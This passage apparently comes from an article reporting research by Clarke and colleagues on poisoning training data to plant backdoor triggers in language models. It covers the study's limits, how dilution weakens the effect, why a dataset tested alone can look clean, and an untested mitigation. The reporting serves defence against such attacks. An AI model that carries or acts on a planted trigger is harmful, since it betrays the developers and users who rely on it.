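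These results come from small models and deliberately constructed data, and the researchers didn't test pretraining. The effect weakened once the data was so diluted that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Even so, a developer can't clear a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone and finding nothing wrong. The test run has to include the clean data that the real run will use. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where examples came from, such as unusual templates, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this, and it wouldn't help against a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of the request.
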